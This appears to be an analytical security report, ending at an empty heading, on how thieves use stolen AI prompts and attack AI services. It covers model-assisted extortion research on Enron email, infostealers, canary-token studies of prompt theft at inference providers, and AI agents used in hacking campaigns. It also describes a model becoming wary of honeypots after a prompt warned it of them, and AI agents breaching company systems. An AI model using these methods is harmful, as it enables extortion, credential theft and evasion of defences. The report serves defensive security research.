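Ransomware is profitable because one standard demand works on anyone who needs their files. Carlini and colleagues expect language models to raise the profit per victim without reducing the number of victims, because a model can read each victim's messages and tailor the demand. If the model's mistakes caused 10% of attempts to fail, the criminal would lose only about 10% of the income.

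They tested the reading part on half a million emails sent and received by 150 employees of Enron. They began with passwords, and compared language models with a standard Google tool that companies use to find sensitive data:

| Method | Passwords found | Share of results that were correct | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard tool | Just over 300 | Just under 70% | $1.50 |
| Language model | More than 600 | Over 95% | About $60–100 |

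The researchers estimated that the language model was the better choice if a password was worth more than 40 cents. When they translated a sample of the emails into Arabic, Bengali and Mandarin, the model found almost as many passwords as in English, while the standard tool found only 21.

The second test was closer to blackmail. The researchers gave Claude 3.5 Sonnet all the emails of one employee at a time and asked it to describe everyone that person was writing to. Although the prompt did not mention affairs, the model correctly worked out that one man was having an affair with a colleague. He discussed groceries and errands with one woman, apparently his wife, and arranged secret meetings with the colleague.

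Companies have secrets of this kind too. The researchers used another model to analyze 680 recordings of Enron's calls and meetings. The analysis cost up to $15 and found three conversations that clearly incriminated the company, including one in which staff planned to invent a reason for shutting down equipment.

Other searches were poor value. A model scanned a million web images and flagged 210 as financially sensitive, but only 12 were. At about one cent per image, each of those 12 cost roughly $800 to find.

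Finding the affair was expensive as well. Only Claude 3.5 Sonnet could do it reliably, and reading the whole collection would have cost several thousand dollars. Suppose it was $3,000. If the price has since fallen 13-fold a year, the average rate that Epoch AI estimated, then 19 months later the same work would cost

$3,000 ÷ 13^(19/12) ≈ $52.

If only one employee in 150 has a secret worth paying for, finding each secret costs $52. A blackmailer who demanded $500 would need more than one victim in ten to pay just to cover that cost, which doesn't include stealing the mail. People probably put more secrets in personal messages than in work email, so finding each secret there could cost less.

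The experiment measured how well a model finds secrets, but it didn't test whether people would pay to protect them. A Finnish case suggests that few do. In October 2020 a hacker who had stolen patients' therapy notes from Vastaamo, a chain of psychotherapy clinics, demanded about €450,000 from the company. When it didn't pay, the hacker emailed the patients and asked each for €200, rising to €500 after a day. In 2024 a court convicted the hacker of 20,745 attempts at extortion and 20 successful ones. About one demand in a thousand succeeded, and at €500 each, the 20 payments would total at most €10,000.

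Few conversations are more private than therapy, so this is strong evidence against the idea that extorting individuals is profitable. But the hacker sent everyone much the same demand and had already published some of the notes, which gave patients less reason to pay. Demands tailored to the few people with the most to lose might have worked better.

In at least one reported case, blackmailers used stolen prompts to seek access to company systems instead of money. In 2024 a hacker stole data from Muah.ai, an AI companion website. The data linked about 1.9 million email addresses to prompts, many of them sexual. That October the security company Malwarebytes relayed reports that criminals had contacted IT workers who appeared in the data and asked for access to their employers' systems. Malwarebytes named no victims, so the evidence is thin. The demand makes sense, though, because criminals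 can sell access to a large company for far more than most individuals could pay.

### Infostealers that describe their victims

Criminals already use AI for a cruder version of this sorting. In September 2026 the security company BlackFog (2026) described Bee Stealer, an infostealer for Windows. Its developer says it copies login data and chat histories from Claude and from Codex, OpenAI's programming agent. It also offers an "AI PC profile", in which a model reads much of the data from an infected computer and describes the likely owner, their work and the services they use.

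The Russian security company BI.ZONE found two infostealers with profiling on sale that month: Bee Stealer, at $300, and AVENGER, which infects Macs. *Даркнет внедряет умный HR* ("The dark web brings in smart HR"; Antipov, 2026) reports that the company had seen only isolated cases of their use. According to the article, the infostealers take chat histories and a model then analyses the stolen data, which suggests that the model's analysis includes the chats.

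BlackFog's analysts confirmed that Bee Stealer's code looks in the places where Claude and Codex keep their data, but not which files it sends to the thief. They also confirmed that the service writes profiles, though their test computer had so little on it that the profile could give only the country. They found no evidence that the AI reads the documents Bee Stealer collects. It may use the chat histories, but BlackFog's original research doesn't establish that.

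Profiling began before September. In July, *New Dolphin X Stealer Employs AI Profiling to Prioritize Targets* (Maundrill, 2026) described an infostealer that ranked its victims. Cisco's Talos researchers later found another infostealer, VOLTA, which uses a model to rank what it steals from each victim, according to *AI-powered infostealer picks out the most profitable parts of your stolen data* (Markovic, 2026).

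Criminals also sell stolen data with these profiles attached. Markovic (2026), *Criminal marketplace sells infostealer logs with AI-written profiles of their owners*, describes a marketplace that the security company Hudson Rock found. Buyers can type a request such as "citrix access to healthcare provider". Citrix is software that many employees use to work remotely. Prices start at $0.25. For $10, a buyer could get the data from a computer at a Canadian eye clinic, probably at the front desk, with 11 saved passwords and 574 cookies.

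That price is no higher than similar data cost before AI profiles existed. *Malware Finances and Operations* (2023) found that 91% of prices on Genesis Market, an older shop for access to infected people's accounts, were between $1 and $20. One listing isn't enough to tell how profiles affect prices. But if they don't raise prices, most of the benefit goes to the buyer, who can find a hospital's login without reading thousands of files. Hudson Rock confirmed that the newer shop was advertising real stolen data but did not confirm any sales.

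AI agents may give infostealers better material for these profiles. Hudson Rock reports a surge in infections that take files from OpenClaw, an AI agent that people run on their own computers. The files include login tokens and the agent's "memory", which describes its user's work and circumstances, so a criminal who has the memory file may not need a model to write a profile.

### Fraud

Fraudsters take money from the people they deceive, though a bank or company may bear the loss by refunding the victim. Private details make the deception more believable. Someone who has read a sales manager's conversations could email a customer about a real order, in the manager's style, and ask for payment to a new bank account. A prompt may also contain a password or an API key, which the thief can use without deceiving anyone.

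In 2025, criminals used customer data stolen from the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase for both fraud and attempted extortion, though the theft did not involve an AI system. They bribed customer-support workers to copy the details of about 70,000 customers, then posed as Coinbase and persuaded some of those customers to hand over their cryptocurrency. They also demanded $20 million from Coinbase to keep the theft quiet. Coinbase refused, and estimated that refunds and repairs would cost it between $180 million and $400 million.

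A chatbot log can hold similar details, but it would be hard to trace a particular fraud to a stolen log because the same names and addresses leak from many places. The lack of well-known cases is therefore weak evidence that such fraud doesn't happen.

### Selling to a competitor

A competitor might pay a great deal for a rival's bids or unreleased designs, but a criminal who offers to sell them risks being reported. In 2006, three people tried to sell Coca-Cola's secrets to PepsiCo. PepsiCo told Coca-Cola, and the FBI arrested the sellers. A company that buys stolen documents also risks a lawsuit that costs more than the documents were worth.

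Competitors who want secrets may prefer to recruit their own source. In 2025 an employee of the payroll-software company Rippling said in a sworn statement that its rival Deel had paid them about €5,000 a month for internal information. Deel denied wrongdoing. If that is true, a year of information would cost about €60,000, thousands of times the price of the eye clinic's data. The buyer could also request specific information, which isn't possible when buying a random employee's conversations from a criminal.

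### Stealing training data

Training data is unusual because AI companies already spend large sums on it. Mercor, an American company, recruits doctors, lawyers and other specialists to write and grade training material for AI developers. Its customers have included OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta.

On 31 March 2026 Mercor confirmed that it was one of thousands of companies affected by malicious code in LiteLLM. TechCrunch linked the code to the TeamPCP group. Hackers using the name of an older extortion group, Lapsus$, claimed to have Mercor's data. According to TechCrunch, the sample they published appeared to include workplace messages and videos of contractors talking to Mercor's AI systems. *Wired* reported that the hackers offered to sell a database of more than 200 gigabytes, nearly a terabyte of source code and three terabytes of video and other material. These sizes are the sellers' claims.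 Neither report mentioned a price, a ransom demand or a buyer.

The attack that hit Mercor had other victims. Hudson Rock counts six high-profile breaches from the attack on LiteLLM and the security tool Trivy, and traces a path from the malicious code to ransomware.

Mercor had an obvious reason to pay. Its customers did too, because the material could reveal what they were teaching their models. *Wired* reported that Meta paused its work with Mercor after the breach. Another AI developer could train its own models on the data. Mercor said it paid its contractors more than $2 million a day, so commissioning a month of their work again would cost about $60 million. A stolen collection would sell for much less, because the buyer can't choose the subjects and takes a legal risk. However, outsiders would struggle to prove that a developer had privately trained on it.

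### Selling to data brokers

Data brokers collect information about people and sell it, mostly for marketing. Companies want to know what people ask chatbots about their products, so there is a market for conversations even when they contain no secrets.

In December 2025 the security company Koi reported that Urban VPN Proxy, a free browser extension with about six million users on Chrome, had been copying people's conversations with ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and other chatbots since July. Several other extensions from the same publisher did the same, and together they all had more than eight million users. They copied conversations even when the user had switched the VPN off. The publisher shared the data with an affiliated broker, BiScience, which turned it into commercial products for its business partners.

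This is the best evidence that anyone earns money from conversations in bulk, but whether it counts as theft is debatable. Urban VPN's privacy policy disclosed that it collected them, but the extension also advertised a feature that claimed to protect people using AI. Most users presumably installed it for the VPN and never read the policy.

Two other Chrome extensions, which OX Security described in January 2026, looked more like ordinary theft. They imitated a legitimate AI assistant and had about 900,000 users between them. They asked for permission to collect anonymous statistics, then sent complete ChatGPT and DeepSeek conversations to their operators every 30 minutes. OX Security did not identify a buyer. The operators could have sold the conversations, searched them for company secrets, or done nothing with them.

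### Exposed, stolen or sold

News reports often describe conversations as "leaked" when someone could have taken them, whether or not anyone did. In October 2026 the news site Cybernews found 17.6 million files, about 22.7 terabytes, in publicly accessible online storage belonging to 302.ai, a service that connects customers to models such as ChatGPT, Claude and DeepSeek. Tech Times UK's *AI Data Leak Exposes 22.7TB of Files* (2026) reports that the files included more than 144,000 chat logs, some with dates of birth and home addresses. Some came from a sex-doll manufacturer's customer-support chatbot.

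A blackmailer would look for embarrassing conversations with addresses attached, but would have had to find them among more than 22 terabytes of pictures, video and sound. Cybernews found no evidence that criminals had opened or downloaded the exposed files, and nobody is known to have profited from them. 302.ai took the files offline after the researchers contacted it.

In another case, a security researcher who goes by Harry copied exposed conversations to analyse them, not to make money. Harry could reach 300 million messages from more than 25 million users of the app Chat & Ask AI, and extracted a sample of a million, according to 404 Media's *Massive AI Chat App Leaked Millions of Users Private Conversations*. Codeway, the app's maker, fixed the flaw within hours of Harry's report in January 2026. Hackread's *Firebase Misconfiguration Exposes 300M Messages From Chat & Ask AI Users* notes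 that the database may have been open for a long time before that, and that it is hard to know whether anyone else copied it.

Criminals have at least tried to sell conversation logs. In early 2025 a user of the crime forum BreachForums offered what they said were 34 million lines of conversations from OmniGPT, another service that connects people to several models, along with 30,000 users' contact details. The offer suggests that the seller expected some demand, but it doesn't show that anyone bought the data or made money from it.

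Very little is publicly documented about what criminals pay for chat logs. Grey-market resellers who reportedly sell their customers' prompts don't publish those prices, and extortionists and their victims usually settle in private. Customers of the infostealer Bee Stealer who get someone's Claude history also get their passwords, cookies and cryptocurrency wallets, so the chats' value can't be worked out from the price of the bundle.

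## What do thieves do with stolen prompts when researchers are watching?

We can learn little from prices about why people steal AI conversations, but some researchers have watched thieves directly. They plant fake secrets and record what thieves do with them. Thieves tried the stolen cloud keys and passwords, sometimes within seconds, and several tried to run AI models at the owner's expense. Most of the bait was keys and passwords, though, so the researchers would probably have missed anyone who stole prompts only to read them.

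### Two million prompts with bait in them

On 19 November, HD Moore, chief research officer of the American industrial security company Dragos, described the largest of these experiments in *Three breaches, endless leaks* (Moore, 2026). Between July and November, Moore's team sent nearly two million prompts to widely used AI services, about as many as the hypothetical firm of 5,000 people would send in the same time. Each prompt contained canary tokens: web links that appeared nowhere else, and credentials such as keys to Amazon's cloud service, AWS. The keys opened empty accounts that logged every attempt to use the keys.

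Suppose the Dragos team puts a new key, far too long to guess, in one prompt and sends it to one provider. If someone tries the key the next day, they or their software must have read that prompt, unless Dragos itself leaked the key. The team could match each attempt to the exact prompt, model and privacy setting, according to KBY Technologies' *Dragos Canary Prompts Found Theft at Three AI Providers*.

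It is harder to tell where along the way someone read the prompt. Many customers use a router, a service that passes their requests to inference providers, and some providers pass them on again. The researchers put the address of an image in each request and recorded which machines fetched the image. Using these records and error messages, they traced about 2,000 routes, several hundred of which included a system they could not identify.

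Using a planted key is also much stronger evidence of theft than opening a planted link. Plenty of ordinary software opens links automatically, but a provider has no good reason to log in to a customer's cloud account.

### Intruders at three providers

Moore's team found that attackers had broken into three inference providers, which it did not name. The earliest break-in happened in mid-July, and none of the three companies knew about the theft until Dragos told them.

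In the largest case, the team had sent one provider a couple of hundred AWS keys, each in a single request, during a few short periods in late October. The intruder got every request from those periods, including some that the provider had rejected before a model processed them. Moore concluded that the intruder was copying requests as they arrived, which works even if the provider keeps no conversation log. In the other two cases, the stolen requests included some marked for zero data retention, a setting that Moore wrote doesn't help when the attacker is already inside.

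In some cases the intruder tested the keys within hours and then explored the accounts, according to The Hacker News' *OpenRouter Drops 3 Providers After Researchers Catch Months of Prompt Theft* (2026). Each action suggests something the intruder may have wanted:

| What the intruder tried | What it could have provided in a real account |
|---|---|
| Listing the stored files | Data to sell, use for extortion or pass to a spy |
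| Searching the places where AWS customers keep passwords and settings | Access to more systems |
| Turning on AI models and creating keys for them | Computing to use or resell |
| Adding new users | A way back in after the owner cancels the stolen key |

The intruder used the keys to send AWS tens of thousands of requests, roughly a hundred or more per key. Checking whether a key works takes only one request, so the intruder was looking for something to take or use. The intruder also tried to turn on AI models, which fits the trade in stolen keys. A spy might also want a company's passwords and a lasting way in, but would have less need to run AI models on the victim's account. Money is therefore the more likely motive, though the evidence doesn't rule out espionage.

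The providers handled real customers' requests alongside the bait, and Dragos thought the intruders almost certainly copied those requests too. Nobody has reported what the intruders did with them. They may have searched the prompts for keys and discarded the rest, or kept everything.

The three break-ins may also be the work of only two attackers, because secrets sent to two of the providers were used together from a single rented server. On 1 November, that same attacker began using Artex, the AI hacking tool that also appeared in reports on the CIA breach, but only to check that keys they already had still worked.

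The Artex tool is as weak a clue to the attacker's identity here as it was in the CIA case. The hackers in the Vapor Panda campaign used it too, but people had copied its code thousands of times. And KBY Technologies reported that its name appeared in only a small fraction of the attacker's traffic.

### Resellers who read their customers' prompts

Other people got the planted secrets without breaking into anything. One marketplace for AI access sends each request to the seller with the lowest price. Moore's team found sellers there who offered models cheaply, turned on ordinary request logging and collected whatever customers sent.

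These sellers looked like individuals on home internet connections. One person in France, using a Mac, took passwords from two prompts and tried by hand to log in to the researchers' servers as an administrator. The same computer was then used to try several of the AWS keys. One key had reached the marketplace through a router whose operator forwarded some customers' requests there without telling them. The Hacker News reports that the operator has since told Dragos it stopped doing this.

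Some of what the sellers did could be innocent. A seller may keep logs to settle a billing dispute or find a fault, and might open an odd link out of curiosity. Trying a stranger's password on their server is much harder to excuse.

Typing passwords by hand is slow, so a seller who planned to make a living from stolen passwords would probably automate it. Doing it by hand suggests an opportunist who noticed the passwords in a log. The low prices aren't good evidence that sellers wanted the prompts either, since *Dragos* (Cornelißen, 2026) found that some of the cheap capacity on such marketplaces runs on stolen keys.

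### The laboratory that opened the links

Moore's team also found that a Chinese AI laboratory's systems had opened the secret links in more than half of the baited prompts sent to its models between July and October, including about two-thirds of those marked for zero data retention or no data collection. The same thing happened when the team sent prompts through American companies that host the laboratory's models.

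Moore's article did not name the laboratory, but Reuters later reported that Dragos had identified it as MiniMax, according to The News International's *MiniMax data exposure warning* (2026). Le Monde Informatique's *MiniMax visé par des soupçons d'exposition de données, Apple retire Talkie* (2026) ("MiniMax suspected of exposing data, Apple removes Talkie") dates the Reuters report to 26 November and describes the people who opened the links as unidentified.

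MiniMax had offered an innocent explanation two days earlier. *Data processing incidents at the inference providers behind OpenRouter* (2026) reports MiniMax's explanation that its security monitoring had extracted links from some requests, stored them in security logs and automatically opened some of them. MiniMax admitted that this had affected zero-data-retention requests. It deleted the recorded links and turned the system off on the routes where it had confirmed the problem. In the requests it checked, it found no sign that anyone outside the company had received prompts or answers, apart from the opened links.

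This is plausible. Security software often opens links to look for malware or fraud, and an automatic check would explain why the laboratory's systems opened so many. The timing fits less well, because the test links were opened 40 to 130 hours after the team sent them, according to *OpenRouter, 미니맥스 프롬프트를 제3자가 읽은 정황에 ZDR 표시 뗐다* ("OpenRouter removes ZDR label over signs that a third party read MiniMax prompts") (송, 2026). A check that late can't do much to protect the user, though it could still help a company find customers who misuse its models.

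Someone also tried to copy private code repositories mentioned in the prompts, using a standard programming tool on another company's cloud. This happened only with prompts sent to this laboratory's models. A security check could include code, but an AI developer might also want private code as training data. There is no public evidence that the laboratory used any of the prompts for training.

Twenty-four days after the team sent one of the prompts, someone posted its secret link in a chat on Feishu, a Chinese workplace app. Within two minutes, three desktop computers and three phones in Beijing and Shanghai had opened the link. Dragos had given the provider only its first eight characters, so the person who posted it must have found the rest in a stored copy.

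Moore took this to mean that someone had kept the full prompt. But MiniMax said its security logs contained links, and a log of links alone would have been enough to explain what happened. The people in the chat may have been employees looking into Dragos' complaint, which would explain why several of them opened the link so quickly. The incident is good evidence that someone kept at least part of the prompt for more than three weeks, but weak evidence that they wanted to spy on customers.

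American companies open links too. The Hacker News reported that one large provider kept returning to a secret link for more than two months after a single request to its search service. Search services have reason to revisit pages, so opening a link doesn't show bad intent by companies in either country.

### What the providers admitted

OpenRouter, a widely used router, responded on 22 November. It said in *Data Processing Incidents on Inference Providers* (2026) that it had removed three providers and withdrawn zero-data-retention status from 125 endpoints, each of which is a provider's entry point for one model. Some of the 125 lost the status only as a precaution. OpenRouter also said that the findings did not show a breach of its own systems, and that it was adapting Dragos' method to test providers continuously.

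The removals don't necessarily confirm the three break-ins. By 1 December, OpenRouter had not named the providers it removed, and neither OpenRouter nor Dragos had said whether they were the three that Dragos had found to be losing data.

Three providers did publish statements, which Cornelißen compares:

| Provider | What went wrong | Requests affected |
|---|---|---|
| Together AI | An AI programming agent put an access token in public code, and an outsider used it to download stored samples of prompts | Requests to three models, mostly on four days in June and July |
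| Phala | An attacker took over a server that lacked some of its usual protections and could read requests as the server processed them | Requests to one DeepSeek model through OpenRouter, from 21 October to 8 November |
| Novita | A routing error sent some requests to MiniMax's own service, where others may have read or stored them | Some MiniMax requests; Novita gave no dates |

Together AI's case provides the most evidence about motive. The thief searched the stolen prompt samples for credentials and then tested the ones they found, according to TrustList's *Together AI says a leaked credential exposed stored prompt samples*. Faisal's (2026) *Together AI Says Its Own Coding Agent Leaked Customer Prompts* reports that the samples came from customers' requests and included five decoy credentials that security researchers had planted.

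This thief had other people's questions and documents to choose from and still looked for keys. That makes the case better evidence of what thieves look for than a prompt written as bait, which may contain little else worth stealing. However, Together AI would have found other uses much harder to detect, because the thief could read the downloaded samples without alerting the company.

Novita's case did not require a thief. Some prompts go to the wrong company by mistake, and an experiment with planted links could record this as a leak even if nobody tried to steal anything.

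### Decoy servers

Researchers can also set up a honeypot, a decoy computer meant to attract attackers. Attackers search honeypots for carelessly stored secrets and not, as far as anyone can tell, for prompts. Their behaviour still shows what thieves do with a key that might give them access to paid AI services.

*Somebody Is Hunting For Your AI API Keys* (hrbrmstr, 2026) describes one such trap. On 29 August, a decoy server gave 17 sets of fake AWS credentials to a machine in Tokyo. Within ten seconds, the machine began trying them on Amazon Bedrock, the AWS service that runs AI models. It made 19 requests to Nova Micro, a small and very cheap model. AWS refused them all because the researchers had given the credentials no permissions.

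The same method appeared on several more days, from other machines rented from Google. By 3 September the machines had taken more than 50 sets of credentials. They had also searched for the files where programs such as Claude and the programming tool Cursor store their keys, so whoever ran them was clearly interested in access to AI. To avoid attention, the operator disguised the software as web crawlers from well-known AI companies, including xAI's GrokBot.

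According to hrbrmstr, the thief could have been checking the keys before selling them, looking for free AI computing, or finding out what else the keys gave access to. Checking fits best, because there were only 19 requests for 17 sets of credentials, little more than one each. But the refusals ended the experiment there, and a thief with a working key might have gone much further, as the intruder did in Dragos' accounts. The researcher also could not tell whether the machines belonged to one person or to several who shared their software.

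Another thief who took credentials from the decoys used software that made 34 requests in one second to check how many emails the account could send and how it was set up for text messages. Someone planning spam or fraud would want to know both. A cloud key can therefore be valuable to people who have no use for AI models, and no one can tell from the key alone what its thief plans to do.

In October 2026 the security company Sekoia described a decoy that looked more like a company's AI assistant. It ran Flowise, software for building AI agents and connecting them to databases and other tools. An intruder stole the server's credentials, then tried to use the agent to help with other attacks, giving it information gathered about real targets.

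This intruder wanted both keys and a working model, perhaps to save money or to hide the attacks from AI companies. If the intruder wanted secrecy, the attempt failed because Sekoia could read the prompts.

### Thieves the bait would miss

These experiments show that people steal secrets from prompts and try to use them, but they can't show how common that motive is, because the decoys catch only thieves who try the keys they find. Suppose 100 intruders copy prompts, but only ten try the keys and the other 90 just read. Researchers would detect at most those ten. If all 100 wanted keys, researchers would catch more thieves, but in both cases everyone they caught would have tried a key.

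An intelligence service is particularly likely to be among the 90. It can learn what officials ask an AI by reading a copy of their prompts, and testing a key could reveal the theft. The same is true of a competitor reading an engineer's questions. Planted links might catch a careless reader, but not a careful one. To catch a blackmailer, researchers would need different bait, such as an embarrassing confession with an email address that appears nowhere else.

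Thieves can also learn to avoid decoys. Tracebit, which sells decoys, asked Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash to help choose targets for an attack on a cloud account. The model reversed its choice when reminded that some of the targets might be honeypots. This was an informal test by a company with a product to sell, but it suggests that an attacker who uses AI could become more cautious by adding one sentence to a prompt. If so, the thieves that decoys catch will increasingly be the hasty ones.

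In real break-ins, the stolen material is genuine, but researchers usually can't see what the thief does next. In NEAR AI's *Security Incident Report* (2026), another inference provider described an intrusion on 8 November. Nobody has publicly linked it to Dragos' experiment. The intruder downloaded the account details of about 100 users and retrieved chat histories, settings and logs from 18 AI agents. Logs also exposed two customers' API keys. The intruder could have wanted the conversations, the keys or everything within reach.

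## Do real attackers choose AI systems over other targets?

Decoys show what thieves do with secrets from an AI system, but not whether they would have preferred another target, such as a mail server. The publicly known break-ins of 2025 and 2026 suggest that most spies still want the mail and records of governments and companies. Some thieves broke into AI products mainly to reach a customer database connected to them. Those who wanted the AI system itself mostly wanted to use the model.

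### Two statistics from CrowdStrike

In June 2026 CrowdStrike published a study of attacks on the technology sector between April 2025 and March 2026. Foreign governments and criminals both targeted technology more than any other industry, according to Claims Journal. CrowdStrike's Adam Meyers said AI companies, including small developers of specialised models, were among the high-value targets.

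The study is less informative about AI than it sounds, because CrowdStrike named no victims and its technology sector includes hardware makers, chip companies, IT consultants and software firms. An attack on a payroll-software company counts as much as an attack on OpenAI. Technology also came first in CrowdStrike's 2022 ranking, published two months before ChatGPT came out, so attackers had reasons to target the sector before the AI boom.

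Attackers sometimes choose a company for reasons that have little to do with what it makes. North Korean operatives use false identities to get remote IT jobs, send most of their salaries to their government and can spy on their employers. They need an employer that hires programmers without meeting them in person, and AI developers are only one kind of company that does.

The Chinese embassy in Washington dismissed the study. A spokesperson said that China opposes hacking and rejects "vilification and smears under the pretext of cybersecurity", and that China and the United States need to work together on AI. The embassy did not discuss any particular attack, but CrowdStrike had not given it the name of any victim.

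In CrowdStrike's *2026 Threat Hunting Report*, from August, ways of gaining access to AI models made up 16% of the MITRE ATLAS techniques the company had observed over the year, according to SiliconANGLE's *CrowdStrike finds AI systems under direct attack as exploit windows shrink* (2026). ATLAS is the American non-profit MITRE's public catalogue of techniques for attacking AI systems. The 16% is therefore a share of the catalogued techniques that CrowdStrike saw, not of all attacks.

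Suppose CrowdStrike saw attackers use techniques from the catalogue 1,000 times in a year, and 160 of those uses gave access to a model. Model access would be 16% of the catalogue total, regardless of how many other techniques CrowdStrike saw. As a share of all the techniques it saw, model access would be 8% if the total were 2,000 and 0.008% if it were two million.

Access to a model can also mean sending it requests, so the figure may include thefts of computing, such as the LLMjacking case of May 2026. It is also not safe to compare the report with earlier editions, because they counted only break-ins with a person at the keyboard and the 2026 edition added automated attacks.

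### What spies with AI tools went after

Vapor Panda is CrowdStrike's name for a Chinese state-backed hacking group. On 17 October 2026 it began using the AI hacking tool Artex, and in 11 days it targeted more than 200 organisations in at least 14 countries. The Hacker News' *Chinese Hackers Use AI-Powered ARTEX to Target Over 200 Organizations Worldwide* (2026) lists the most notable:

| Kind of target | Where or what |
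|---|---|
| Foreign ministries | Latin America, Europe, Asia and the Middle East |
| Other government bodies | A Middle Eastern interior ministry; one European country's presidency, prime minister's office, and defence, justice, finance and intelligence bodies |
| American organisations | 19 in pharmaceuticals, chips, defence, nuclear technology and finance |
| Telecoms companies | The United States, Belgium and the Philippines |

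According to Cornelißen (2026), in *ARTEX*, most of the targets were foreign ministries and other government bodies. The Hacker News' list includes no AI developers or inference providers. Some of the chip companies may work on AI, and a ministry may well have an AI assistant. But in the theft with the most public detail, the attackers read mailboxes at a Greek government body.

Zorz (2026), in *AI agents scale and speed up Chinese-linked attacks*, explains that a person picked the targets and the AI worked out what to do next, so the choice of targets reflects what the operators or their superiors wanted. Vapor Panda had targeted governments, think tanks and the energy sector since 2021, and CrowdStrike thought that Artex helped a small team reach more organisations without changing its mission. Meyers told Kapko (2026), in *China-backed threat group used agentic AI pentesting tool*, that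 the group tends to focus on industries and places that Beijing considers economically or politically important, which would include a foreign ministry regardless of how it stores its information.

A list of targets is harder to interpret when attacks are cheap. In one break-in, the part of Artex that makes plans read about 1.4 billion tokens, which would cost $1,400 at an assumed price of $1 per million. At that price, a spy agency can attack organisations that only mildly interest it, so being on the list doesn't show that an organisation was a priority. Vapor Panda could also have added a few AI companies at little extra cost, and perhaps it did, since The Hacker News names only some of the 200 targets.

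Vapor Panda also had little need to steal a model, because it ran Artex mostly on DeepSeek, along with a commercial model that CrowdStrike could not identify. Its choices are good evidence that spies with access to AI still want diplomats' mail, but much weaker evidence about whether another agency would steal a model that nobody can buy or download.

Storm-0940, Microsoft's name for another group aligned with the Chinese state, seems to have had a different plan. IntelFusions' *AI agent tied to China's Storm-0940 hits software vendors* (2026) describes research by the cloud-security company Wiz on an attacker whose activity overlapped with the group's. The attacker spent October trying to break into IT and software vendors to reach the customer data they held, but most attempts failed.

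A vendor is an efficient target because one break-in can expose hundreds of customers. An inference provider is attractive for this reason, but so is a company that stores payroll or dental records.

Other attackers with AI tools also chose traditional targets. An unknown group used Artex against South Korean financial institutions and took data, according to CrowdStrike's *Unknown Threat Actor Uses AI-Driven ARTEX to Target South Korean Finance* (2026). Zorz reports that Chinese-speaking hackers used another AI tool against educational institutions in Africa and Latin America and exported a database. In November 2025 Anthropic reported that Chinese state-backed hackers had used Claude Code against about 30 organisations, including technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Those hackers already had access to an AI company's model and used it to attack other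 organisations.

### AI products as a way into ordinary records

Drift is a chat application that companies use to chat with visitors to their websites. It needs access to a company's customer records so that it can look visitors up and pass their details to the sales staff. In August 2025, thieves used stolen Drift tokens to copy records from Salesforce over about ten days. Google estimated that the thefts could have affected more than 700 organisations.

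Google's researchers concluded that the thieves mainly wanted credentials. After copying the records, the thieves searched them for passwords, AWS keys and tokens for Snowflake, a data-storage service. Customers sometimes paste such secrets into support requests, which companies may keep in Salesforce. The internet company Cloudflare found 104 of its own API tokens in the stolen data and replaced them all.

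The thieves therefore used an AI product to reach an ordinary database, where they looked for the same things thieves have looked for in stolen prompts. They may not have cared that Drift was a chatbot. In November 2025 attackers used a similar connection between Salesforce and Gainsight, software that helps companies keep their customers. Google knew of more than 200 Salesforce accounts they might have reached. Drift and Gainsight both had access to other companies' records.

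Sophos describes another case, from April 2026. An employee of Vercel, a web-hosting company, had signed up for the AI productivity tool Context.ai with a work Google account and granted the tool all the permissions requested. Thieves who broke into Context.ai used those permissions to get into Vercel's internal systems. Context.ai was useful to them because it held permissions from other companies.

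AI products may be especially good for this purpose, because an assistant is more useful when it can read its owner's mail, calendar and files. Sophos cites a survey in which 71% of large companies had AI agents with access to their core business systems, but only 16% managed that access effectively. Saviynt, which co-published the survey, sells software for managing access, so it had an interest in the second figure being low.

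Thieves also target AI keys along with other credentials. Sophos describes malicious code in Nx Console, an add-on for a popular code editor, that took developers' credentials for Anthropic, AWS, GitHub and the password manager 1Password, among others.

Thieves may also pick up prompts and AI-generated data in the course of other attacks. Sophos' researchers saw criminals suggest this on underground forums. Forum users exaggerate, but this would make sense because the files are small and might be valuable later.

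### Two intrusions at Anthropic

Two incidents in 2026 came closer to an AI developer's most valuable property. Neither involved a known spy or criminal group.

On 26 October Cathedral, a months-old security start-up, announced that its AI agents had got into Anthropic's business systems in under 12 hours. They went through third-party software for sales, personnel and IT, according to Chowdhary (2026), in *AI Agents Reached Anthropic Systems in Under 12 Hours*. Anthropic confirmed that Cathedral had reached a limited set of these systems:

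| What Cathedral reached | What it did not reach, according to Anthropic |
|---|---|
| Pay and job offers | Model weights |
| Meeting transcripts | Source code |
| Slack messages, including some about advanced models | Customers' conversations with Claude |

The intruders also saw some customers' contact and account details, according to eSecurity Planet's *AI Agents Breached Anthropic's Business Systems...* (October 2026).

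Cathedral and Anthropic disagree about how serious this was and how well Cathedral behaved. Anthropic said that its monitoring had detected some of the activity before Cathedral reported it, and that it cut off access the same day. It accused Cathedral of overstating the danger to national security, not disclosing all its testing and breaking the rules for outside researchers. Cathedral replied that it had looked at as little data as possible and followed normal research standards. Both companies have a commercial interest in how serious the break-in looks, since an alarming one could win customers for Cathedral and lose them for Anthropic.

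The two accounts also differ on timing. Tangermann (2026), in *Elon Musk-Linked Startup Says Its AI Agents Hacked Anthropic in Just Hours*, reports that, according to Anthropic, Cathedral spent days trying to break into Anthropic's own software before giving up and turning to the business software. The accounts could both be true if Cathedral's 12 hours started when it changed targets.

If Anthropic is right, Cathedral ended up with pay records because they were easier to reach, not because it wanted them more. A real spy might also settle for what was easier to reach and still learn something useful, since staff messages about unreleased models could reveal which experiments worked and what the company planned next. Anthropic said it had no evidence that anyone besides Cathedral had used the flaws.

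The earlier incident involved the model itself. In April 2026 *Bloomberg* reported that a small group from a private online forum had gained access to Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had offered only to selected organisations because the model was so good at finding software flaws. One member worked for an Anthropic contractor, and that person's access helped the group get in. Anthropic said it was investigating a report of unauthorised access through a supplier's systems and had found no sign that its own systems were affected.

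A member told *Bloomberg* that the group wanted to play with new models, not cause harm. Intruders have an obvious reason to say that, but the group reportedly used the model regularly for harmless tasks and avoided questions about hacking, which fits that claim.

This group chose an AI system over other targets because no database or mailbox could have given them what they wanted, and they didn't need to copy the weights to get it. An intelligence service might also be satisfied with access to such a model, at least until the developer noticed, but it would probably keep that access secret rather than tell a journalist.

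### What the public record misses

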